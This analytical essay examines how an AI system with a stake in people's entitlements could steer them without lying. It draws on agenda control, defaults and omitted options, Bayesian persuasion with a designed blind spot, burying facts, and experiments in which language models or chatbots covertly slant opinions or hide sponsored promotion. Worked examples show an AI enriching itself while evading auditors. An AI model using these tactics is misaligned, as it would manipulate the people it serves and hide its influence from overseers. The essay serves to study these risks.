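In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) proved a theorem about simple majority votes between pairs of alternatives that vary in at least two respects. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. An equilibrium is an alternative that no other can defeat. As the explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* states the result, if there is no equilibrium, all the alternatives belong to one cycle, so some sequence of majority votes leads from any starting point to any other. An equilibrium requires a rare arrangement of the voters, such as perfect symmetry around a centre, according to notes on Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting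 Models* (1979).

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, relaxed the assumption about distance. He required only that each person's preferences vary continuously across the alternatives and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. More alarmingly, he also concluded that an agenda can lead to alternatives that every voter likes less than some other available one.

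An invented case shows how this could happen to holders. An AI system owes three groups a pool of 12 units, keeps whatever they do not allocate, and proposes new readings of how to divide the pool. Each group cares only about its own share and considers only the current vote.

| Division on the table | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Kept by the AI | Who voted for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
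| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| After the first vote | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Groups 1 and 2 |
| After the second vote | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Groups 1 and 3 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Groups 2 and 3 |

After three majority votes, all three groups are worse off than when they started, and the system holds three quarters of the pool. Nobody has lied to them or stopped them from voting as they wished.

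The trick works only if the system knows what each group prefers, the groups fail to see where the votes are heading, and nobody else can propose an option. If any group could bring back the original division for a last vote, all three would choose it, so the system's power comes as much from deciding when the voting stops as from deciding the order of the votes.

Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, add a reason to doubt that real agendas move outcomes so far. They analysed the geometry of such votes and found that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' positions than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end near that centre. Shepsle answered McKelvey by changing the procedure, and considered having voters decide one attribute at a time. Both answers leave the AI system some influence, because it could still choose among the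 central readings, and under Shepsle's procedure someone has to decide what counts as one attribute.

### Defaults, deadlines, effort and missing options

Even when the holder of an entitlement decides alone and understands the question, the way the choice is set up can affect what she gets. This setup, called the choice architecture, consists of which options appear, which one applies if she does nothing, how long she has to decide, and how much work each option takes.

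Leaving an option out is the most direct of these devices, and it doesn't depend on any theory of psychology. A holder who sees only "narrow" and "middle" can't answer "broad" unless she thinks of it herself and has some way to say so. Omission also works on the divided group above, where the system can produce any of the three results with a single vote. If it leaves out B, the group chooses M. If it leaves out M, the group chooses N, and if it leaves out N, the group chooses B.

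Defaults and deadlines work together. Suppose the narrow reading applies to everyone who hasn't replied within 30 days. Silence then counts as accepting that reading, so the system benefits whenever a holder forgets, falls ill or puts the letter aside. A reply would still bind the system, but how many people send one depends partly on how much effort it takes.

*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) measured how effort and information affect whether people claim a real entitlement. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps poor households in the United States buy food, but people must apply for it. Only 42% of eligible elderly people were enrolled in 2012, although the benefit averages about $1,500 a year, or 15% of household income for those eligible. The experiment covered about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania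 who weren't enrolled but probably qualified, because they already received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. The control group received nothing. People in the information group received a letter saying that they probably qualified, a reminder postcard, and the number of the state office where they could apply. People in the assistance group received almost the same letter, but with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the application with them, helped them collect the documents, and dealt with later questions from the state.

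| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Rough cost per additional enrollee |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6% | – |
| Information | 11% | $20 |
| Information and assistance | 18% | $60 |

People in all three groups were legally entitled to the same benefits. A letter nearly doubled the share who obtained them, and a letter plus help by phone tripled it. About 30% of people called in each group that received letters, so the difference between 11% with the letter alone and 18% with help probably came from the help itself rather than the prospect of it. Leaving out the reminder postcard reduced the effect of information by about a fifth, which suggests that some people had forgotten and would also miss a deadline if they weren't reminded of it.

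The way a choice is arranged can increase what people obtain. A system meant to help people get what they are entitled to could send the letters and fill in the forms. But a system with the opposite aim wouldn't need to obstruct anyone. It could just withhold help, which was already the default in Pennsylvania.

Help can also miss the people who need it most. The people who enrolled because of the letters and calls were less sick than the average enrollee in the control group and qualified for smaller benefits, and the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did. The outreach design therefore changed which people claimed as well as how many, which an auditor who saw enrolment triple could easily overlook. The experiment is a limited guide to how people read their entitlements, because nobody disputed what SNAP covered. It measured whether people claimed a benefit whose terms were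 settled, not how they interpreted unsettled terms.

### How strong is choice architecture in general?

Researchers call a change in choice architecture a "nudge" if it leaves people free to choose otherwise, and they disagree sharply about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled the published experiments and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, as quoted by the research blog Data Colada. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread within them. If the results follow a bell curve, 0.43 means that the average nudged person goes further in the intended direction than about two thirds of people who were not nudged.

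But journals tend to publish experiments that worked. If ten teams test a useless nudge and only the one that gets a positive result by chance publishes, the literature will contain one success and no failures. Mertens and colleagues found moderate signs of this publication bias. Their estimate depended heavily on how severe they assumed the bias was. It fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.03 if they assumed severe bias.

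Others then tried to estimate the publication bias from the data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several statistical models of which results get published. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04, and the figure Szászi and colleagues obtained with a different method as −0.01. On these figures, the typical nudge has almost no effect.

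Data Colada objected to averaging the studies at all, arguing that they differ so much in what they changed and what they measured that the average is meaningless, with or without a correction. Maier and colleagues had also found large differences between studies. According to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, they accepted that some nudges might be effective even though the evidence was against an average effect. Defaults are the most likely to be effective, and even some sceptics make an exception for them.

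The average effect is the wrong measure for a holder facing an AI system, because it describes what happens if someone picks a nudge at random from the literature. A system with a stake in the holder's reading would have no reason to pick at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible layouts move 5 people in 100 towards the narrow reading and the other half move 5 in 100 towards the broad one. The average effect is zero, but a system that can identify which layouts do which can move 5 in 100 in either direction. A system that talks to millions of people could identify them by testing different layouts.

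The dispute still weakens premise 4 of the argument, that the system can predict how a change will affect an answer. If experts on nudges can't say in advance which ones will work, that premise needs its own evidence. Some small features of a screen may also have little effect on people. In an experiment on choosing books, described later, placement alone did little.

### Machines that learn how to arrange a choice

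*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) gave an early sign that machines could learn this kind of prediction. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced the work, led by Amir Dezfouli, in *AI's influence on human decision making*. The researchers used neural networks to model how people choose, and trained an artificial opponent against those models to arrange a task so that choices drifted towards a target. The method worked in three experiments, which involved selecting actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player. These were simple laboratory tasks, very different from asking someone what she is owed. The experiments are old now, but they showed that a system can learn to steer choices from a model of behaviour without understanding the person's reasons.

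Language models made the same thing possible with opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour "good" for half of these writers and "bad" for the other half.

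Writers with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Laziness explains part of this, because people who finished quickly were more affected. But those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still shifted noticeably. Writers also composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant.

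The assistant's slant also affected people's answers in a survey after the task. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. The effects were small, with *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

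The experiment doesn't show how long the new opinions lasted. The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, which makes the result more relevant to entitlements, since many holders will never have considered what "a full life" includes. But they also made the assistant strongly one-sided to find out what was possible, and this limits the result's relevance because a system might need a weaker slant to avoid notice.

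Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, investigated how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with such an assistant, replaying each session on screen and asking what the person had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. They found that writers usually began with their own ideas, but a suggestion appeared before they had finished thinking. The writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. If it seemed broadly true, they accepted it and added examples from their own lives, which made the idea feel like theirs.

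The assistant's suggestions could easily win a writer's agreement. One writer had planned to stress the benefits of social media but adopted a series of critical points because they "weren't wrong". Across the sessions, essays written with the critical assistant focused on addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those written with the favourable one focused on staying in touch with people around the world. Rejected suggestions sometimes influenced the essays too, because some writers argued against them and so still wrote about the assistant's topic.

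Suppose the holder writes down, with the AI system's help, what "the means of a full life" covers. If the system's suggestions keep bringing up the burden on other people and the expectations of those who made the promise, she can edit or delete them all and still end up writing about burdens and expectations. If she had written instead about pain, work and the years she has left, she might have reached the broad reading. An auditor would find a document mostly in her own words that includes her own experiences.

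Nobody has run this experiment on entitlements, and the link between suggested and chosen topics in the 1,291 sessions is a correlation. But in the interviews, the writers said they felt in charge because they could change anything on the page, which explains why a holder might not object. One said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Bhat and colleagues reply that the writers could refuse any suggestion but had no say in which ideas the assistant showed them.

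## Steering with true information

The wording of a question and the order of the options affect how a holder interprets what she already knows, but an AI system can also influence her by giving her new information. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as "influencing behavior via provision of information", rather than changing someone's incentives or making a course of action easier. A rule against false statements still permits this kind of persuasion. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain from it, even when the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader wants.

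### An assessment with a blind spot

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report whatever his investigation finds but can choose how to investigate. An AI system could do the same with a holder. Suppose existing care would serve 30% of people in her position well enough. She wants to claim what she needs and no more, so she will choose the narrow reading only if she is at least 50% confident that existing care would serve her well enough. If she knows only the 30% figure, she will choose the broad reading.

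The system now offers to assess her needs. If existing care would serve her, the assessment always returns "no unmet need found". If it wouldn't, the assessment still returns that result 3/7 of the time, perhaps because it covers pain and mobility but not memory or sleep. The system tells her all this in advance and reports the result honestly. The results for 100 such holders are as follows.

| | "No unmet need found" | "Unmet need found" | Total |
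|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care would serve them | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Existing care would not serve them | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

By Bayes's rule, a holder who hears "no unmet need found" should now have this much confidence that existing care would serve her:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

This is just enough for her to choose the narrow reading. So 60 in 100 holders choose it, although it is right for only 30 of them. With the same numbers, the prosecutor gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

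The system can't do better by making the assessment less sensitive. If the assessment missed half of the people with unmet needs instead of 3/7, a favourable result would leave the holder only 46% confident that she has no unmet needs, and she would stick with the broad reading.

Nobody has deceived these holders, and each is exactly as confident as the evidence warrants. But as a group they make no more correct choices with the assessment than without it. Without it, all 100 choose the broad reading, which is right for 70. With it, the 40 who choose "broad" are all right and so are half of the 60 who choose "narrow", which again makes 70. A perfect assessment would have made all 100 right. The mistakes now hurt the holders instead of the system, because 30 people go without a treatment they need, whereas without the assessment 30 people claimed one they didn't need. If the system keeps 10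 units under the narrow reading and 1 under the broad one, as before, it keeps an average of 6.4 units per person with this assessment, compared with 1 unit without it and 3.7 with a perfect one.

### How much the system can gain

Evidence can't change a rational person's confidence on average. Here 40% of holders end up at zero and 60% end up at 50%, and the average is still the 30% they started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any spread of beliefs with the same average can result from some inquiry, so the system can choose whichever spread suits it best.

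To find the best spread, they plot the system's payoff against the holder's confidence and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of this curve at her starting confidence is the highest average payoff the system can get. If the payoff is 1 when she chooses "narrow" and 0 otherwise, the plot is a step, at 0 below 50% confidence and at 1 from there on. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 0% confidence to 1 at 50%, so its height at her starting confidence of 30% is 0.6. More generally, if she starts at confidence *p* and requires a higher confidence *t*, the system can get her to choose "narrow" with probability *p*/*t*. If she required 90% confidence, this probability would be one third.

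The step matters because it lets the system lower her confidence in cases where that doesn't change her choice, in exchange for raising it in cases where it does. A holder who falls from 30% to zero chooses "broad" either way, so the system loses nothing when her confidence drops. If she could instead claim a share of the treatment in proportion to her doubts, her average claim would be the same whatever assessment the system chose. A question with only a few fixed answers therefore lets the system shift her average choice in a way that a graduated one might not. If she started at 55%, she would already choose "narrow", so the system would do best not to assess her.

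Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that a persuader may reveal less when the two parties' preferences are closer together, so a system that shares some of the holder's aims won't necessarily tell her more.

### What the result assumes

*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) sets out the standard assumptions. Each side knows what the other wants, and both start from the same beliefs (a common prior). The persuader publicly commits to an inquiry before anyone knows the result, and the listener knows exactly how the inquiry works. The paper separates three ways these assumptions can fail: the persuader may be uncertain, the listener may be unable to see how the inquiry works, and nobody may be able to enforce the announced policy.

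Commitment is the most surprising of these assumptions, because it helps the persuader. If the system could report "no unmet need found" whatever the assessment showed, a rational holder would ignore the report and choose the broad reading. An auditor who guarantees that the system reports every result honestly gives the holder a reason to listen, which makes this kind of steering possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of American prosecutors. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but they still decide which tests to order and whom to question.

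Perfect commitment isn't always necessary. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a persuader who can't commit may do just as well if the listener has a suitable way to punish him. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, consider another apparent weakness: the holder must choose "narrow" when she is exactly undecided. They find that this rarely matters when there are finitely many options. If she chose "broad" at exactly 50%, the system could make the assessment miss 42% of unmet needs instead of 3/7 (about 43%). A favourable result would then come 59.4% of the time and leave her slightly more than 50% confident. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* also shows that the persuasion result usually survives small failures of commitment.

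The common prior protects the holder more than it protects the system. Suppose she believes existing care would serve 30 people in 100, but it would serve only 10. The same assessment still returns "no unmet need found" for about 49 of the 100, and all 49 choose the narrow reading, which is right for only 10 of them. The number who choose correctly falls from 90 without the assessment to about 61 with it, so the assessment now does harm. A system with better data than the holder would have the information to predict this.

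Holders also aren't perfect Bayesians, and the 60% limit applies only to those who reason correctly. One common mistake is to ignore the starting figure and ask only whether a result is more likely if the claim is true. Someone who does this starts, in effect, from 50%, so she would choose "narrow" even if the assessment returned "no unmet need found" for everybody. Other holders may make the opposite mistake and distrust everything the system reports. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows how to account for errors like the first by changing the persuader's payoff curve and then solving the problem as before. It also studies persuaders who release information in stages, as an assistant does in a conversation.

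More basically, the model may not fit at all. One objection in the *LessWrong* discussion *Bayesian persuasion* is that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases. The running example avoids this problem by treating "existing care would serve her" as either true or false. Some of what decides a reading is factual, such as whether a treatment works. But no assessment can establish how generously the word "full" ought to be read, and the model doesn't cover that part of her decision.

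### Can a sceptical holder force everything out?

An older result suggests that hiding information should be futile. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed persuaders who must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. They argued that a listener who knows the persuader is informed will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose the new treatment adds 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 healthy years, and the holder considers each number equally likely. The AI system knows the figure and can either prove it to her or stay silent. It doesn't know how many expected years would persuade her to choose the broad reading, so it wants her to expect as few as possible.

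1. If the system always stayed silent, she would expect the average, 5 years. The system would then do better to reveal a figure of 0, 2 or 4.
2. Once she realises this, silence can only mean 6, 8 or 10, and she expects 8. The system would now rather reveal a 6.
3. Silence then means 8 or 10, so she expects 9, and the system would rather reveal an 8.
4. Silence now means 10, so she knows the figure in every case.

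This is called unravelling. If it worked reliably, a holder would need only a rule against lying and a suspicious mind.

It depends on her knowing that the system has the figure. Suppose there is a half chance that nobody has measured the benefit, and the system can't prove that it doesn't know. The system may now be silent because it has no figure to reveal. If it reveals benefits of 0, 2, 4 and 6 years but hides 8 and 10, a rational holder who hears nothing expects 6 years. An unmeasured treatment has an average benefit of 5 years and a hidden figure has an average of 9, and when the system is silent, the benefit is three times as likely to be unmeasured as hidden. The system then has no reason to change its policy. A holder who would claim any treatment worth at least 7 years will choose "narrow" when she hears nothing, even if the true figure is 10. People will often be in this position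 with an AI system, since few can tell what it has read, measured or inferred.

Unravelling also doesn't defeat the assessment with a blind spot, because the system already reports everything that assessment finds. Scepticism forces the system to disclose what it has found, but doesn't force it to look for what it chose to leave out. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same outcomes even if the persuader may conceal results, provided that what he does disclose is verifiable and the listener knows which inquiry he ran.

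The holder could instead be sceptical about the choice of assessment. She could announce that she will choose "broad" unless the system runs an assessment that misses nothing. If the system believed her, it would comply, because it could then get 30 narrow readings in 100 rather than none. She loses nothing by making the threat, because the original assessment left her undecided anyway. But she has to know that a better assessment is possible, and she may learn that only from the system or from a competing adviser.

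The other way to defeat unravelling is to disclose too much. If the system gives her the figure on page 900 of a report, it has disclosed it, so she has no silence to treat as bad news. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) cites a finding that only one or two in a thousand retail software buyers look at the licence agreement before they buy. A system that can produce relevant facts without limit could bury almost anything. Later experiments suggest that packing in facts may also be part of what makes AI systems persuasive.

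### When the landlord writes down the tenant's rights

Furth-Matzkin's experiments tested how people respond when the other side misstates or omits their rights. They show how much people rely on that side's account of what it owes them. But they involved no AI adviser, and they didn't test how people read an unsettled guarantee, because Massachusetts law gave a definite answer.

In the first experiment, 397 Massachusetts residents imagined that they were renting a flat in Boston. Each read and signed one of three leases that were identical except for one clause. In the first lease, the clause acknowledged the landlord's liability for damage caused by negligence. In the second, it disclaimed that liability, although state law makes such a disclaimer void. In the third, it covered keys and locks instead, and the lease did not mention liability. The participants then read that they had complained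 about a leaking roof, that the landlord had done nothing for two months, and that rain had ruined their television. A repair would cost $200. They wrote what they would do.

In the second experiment, 105 people judged whether the landlord had to pay. They could search the web and would earn a $2 bonus for the right answer, which was yes. The third experiment repeated the first with 405 people, a random half of whom received an accurate statement of the law.

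| | Liability acknowledged | Lease silent | Liability disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage themselves (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (first experiment) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Believed the landlord must pay (second experiment) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Would pay themselves, not told the law (third experiment) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would pay themselves, told the law (third experiment) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

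The silent lease comes closest to steering with true information, since nothing in it was false. In the first experiment, removing the clause that acknowledged liability raised the share who would pay from 2% to 16%, and adding the void disclaimer raised it by only 7 more points. Silence therefore accounted for two thirds of the total effect. Among people who were renting at the time, the three figures were 5%, 9% and 20%, so silence accounted for only about a quarter. In both cases, the tenants didn't reason like Grossman and Milgrom's listener, who would have suspected that a landlord who left out the rules on liability was hiding something.

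The silent lease led more people to look further when they had a reason to. In the second experiment, 91% of those with a silent lease searched the web, compared with 57% of those with the disclaimer. An official-looking answer seems to discourage searching more than no answer does. Many people who searched were still mistaken. Among those who had read the disclaimer, 52% of searchers gave the right answer, compared with 6% of those who didn't search. These groups are small, and because people chose whether to search, their earlier beliefs may explain part of the gap. Most searchers (83%) spent no more than ten minutes searching.

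In the third experiment, informing people of the law reduced the share of disclaimer readers who would pay from 22% to 5% and raised the share who thought they would probably win in court from 25% to 74%. Once people had this information, the differences between the three leases were no longer statistically significant. A well-designed AI adviser could give every tenant this kind of help.

All of these results come from people saying what they would do about an imaginary television. The legal information was also short, correct and free, and it arrived just when people needed it, which Furth-Matzkin acknowledges is unlike most real disclosure. The tenants recovered because someone could tell them what the law was, and nobody can do that for a holder whose own answer settles what her guarantee means. An honest adviser could tell her that the system's preferred reading doesn't bind her, but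 she would still have to work out her own.

Void clauses are common outside the laboratory. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, Furth-Matzkin had earlier examined 70 Massachusetts leases and found that 73% contained at least one unenforceable clause. Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports on a study of 170,000 Philadelphia leases from 2005 to 2019, which found that the leases were highly likely to contain unenforceable terms and increasingly favoured landlords. A major reason was that more landlords were using shared forms that landlord associations had originally written. A landlord who copies such a form may mislead a tenant without knowing it. Similarly, a system with a trained habit can steer a holder without planning to.

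### Reminding workers what they signed

A noncompete clause forbids an employee from joining a competitor after leaving. Some American states refuse to enforce these clauses, but employers there use them anyway. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable, including their own. Employees' beliefs barely varied with the law. About 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed that their state did so, compared with about 70% in states that don't, according to Jotwell's review of an earlier version of the paper.

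Employees who wrongly thought their clause was enforceable also put less effort into looking for jobs with competitors, who might have corrected the mistake. Employers seem to reinforce it too. Among employees with a noncompete and an offer from a competitor, 71% of those whose clause was unenforceable had received a reminder of it from their employer, compared with about a third of otherwise similar employees. This comparison comes from a survey, so it doesn't prove that employers were exploiting the mistake. Such a reminder need not contain anything false, since the employee did sign the clause and the employer only has to leave out that no court would enforce it.

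Prescott and Starr then told employees whether their own noncompete was enforceable. The information mattered, but the clause still influenced their decisions. Correct information helped these employees less than it helped Furth-Matzkin's tenants, perhaps because an employee who knows she would win in court can still fear being sued, worry about her reputation, or feel that she ought to keep a promise. Similarly, a holder whose beliefs about her guarantee have been corrected might still be reluctant to insist on the broad reading against a system she depends on every day.

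*Clause and Effect*, a field experiment with two finance firms, measured what workers did rather than what they said they would do. The researchers offered short-term contracts to freelance recruiters, making about 14,000 offers and randomly varying whether the contract included a noncompete and how prominent it was. Removing the clause increased movement between the competing firms by 36–52% and raised workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12–17%. These figures don't isolate the effect of belief, because removing a clause changes both the worker's legal position and her beliefs about it. But many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended, so a true statement about their contract reached them just as they became available to work for a competitor. An AI system that talks to a holder every day could time each true statement even more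 precisely.

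## How far AI systems have been shown to move people

Unlike a lease, letter or application form, a conversational AI system can respond to each doubt a person raises about their entitlements. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how much conversations with AI change what people believe, buy and give away. Their results range from no measurable effect to nearly tripling how often people made the choice a sponsor wanted. None tested how people interpret their entitlements.

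### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

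The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, 43 of them returned for a second attempt. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

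| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

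The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment. Its lead before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points. The gap narrowed after coaching, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average. If a holder's leaning towards the broad reading worked like an opinion about policy, a shift of that size would leave someone at 90 still favouring it but take someone at 60 to 47. Undecided holders are again the most at risk, but among people who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

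The fourth experiment measured real donations from participants, who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3%. The AI's advantage therefore extends to persuading people to give up money, at least when the sum is tiny.

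### Why the advantage vanished at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, even though people talked to the slower system for just as many turns.

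The likely reason is that the limits left less room for information. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. People who talked to a restricted system rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between humans and AI systems.

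This doesn't show how the claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiment also restricted speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. Slowing the AI to human speed removed less than a third of its effect, and it still persuaded people as well as a coached elite debater.

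An earlier, larger study had already suggested that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, randomly assigning the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some better-known techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Talking to a model was also 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one.

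The project also tested premise 4 of the argument, that a system can predict how its words will change someone's answer. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would move a person furthest, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-source models. It made the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. A system can therefore predict people's responses well enough to become more persuasive, though so far only modestly.

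Information about the individual added less. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and some also received details such as age and party, but this raised persuasion by an average of only 0.4 points and never by more than 1 point. That weakens the common fear that an AI system will find each person's private weakness. It is less reassuring for holders as a group, because a system that can shift opinions without knowing much about anyone can do so across a whole population. An assistant that had known someone for years would also have far more information about them than these models had.

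### More persuasive and less accurate

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI system, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In those settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

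When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, and a rule against false statements might leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

Listeners are poor at catching these errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. So if a holder feels well informed about her entitlement after a conversation, she can't take that feeling as evidence that she is.

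### Steering people towards a sponsored book

A holder's reading of an entitlement is a choice, which is more definite than what opinion scales measure. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a real catalogue, which they would then receive. Without telling the participants, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the rest on average, and someone choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time.

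Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Sponsored books appeared near the top of the search results or first in the chatbot's list. In three groups, the chatbot also had instructions to persuade participants to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while in another the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

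| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, scored as zero for participants who noticed no promotion. The low scores mostly reflect participants who noticed nothing. In the group with unconcealed persuasion and no labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the time when they named promoted books.

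Placement had little effect, and the difference between search and chat placement could be chance. What the chatbot said had a far larger effect, which labels didn't reduce by a statistically significant amount. Concealment did reduce it, roughly halving the excess over the 20% expected from blind choice. A system that conceals its influence therefore loses some of it but keeps a considerable amount.

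People also mostly stood by their choices. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it, with or without persuasion from the chatbot. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

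This stability may mean that the chatbot helped people find books they really liked, in which case it did them no harm. It could instead mean that people are reluctant to reverse a choice once they have found reasons for it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The stakes were also low, since getting a less enjoyable book is a much smaller loss than missing out on a medical treatment.

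### Manipulative tactics may add little

Salvi and colleagues tested chatbots that served a sponsor. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked whether a hidden goal is enough to sway people or whether a system also needs psychological tricks. They gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person talked to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or one with the same kind of aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

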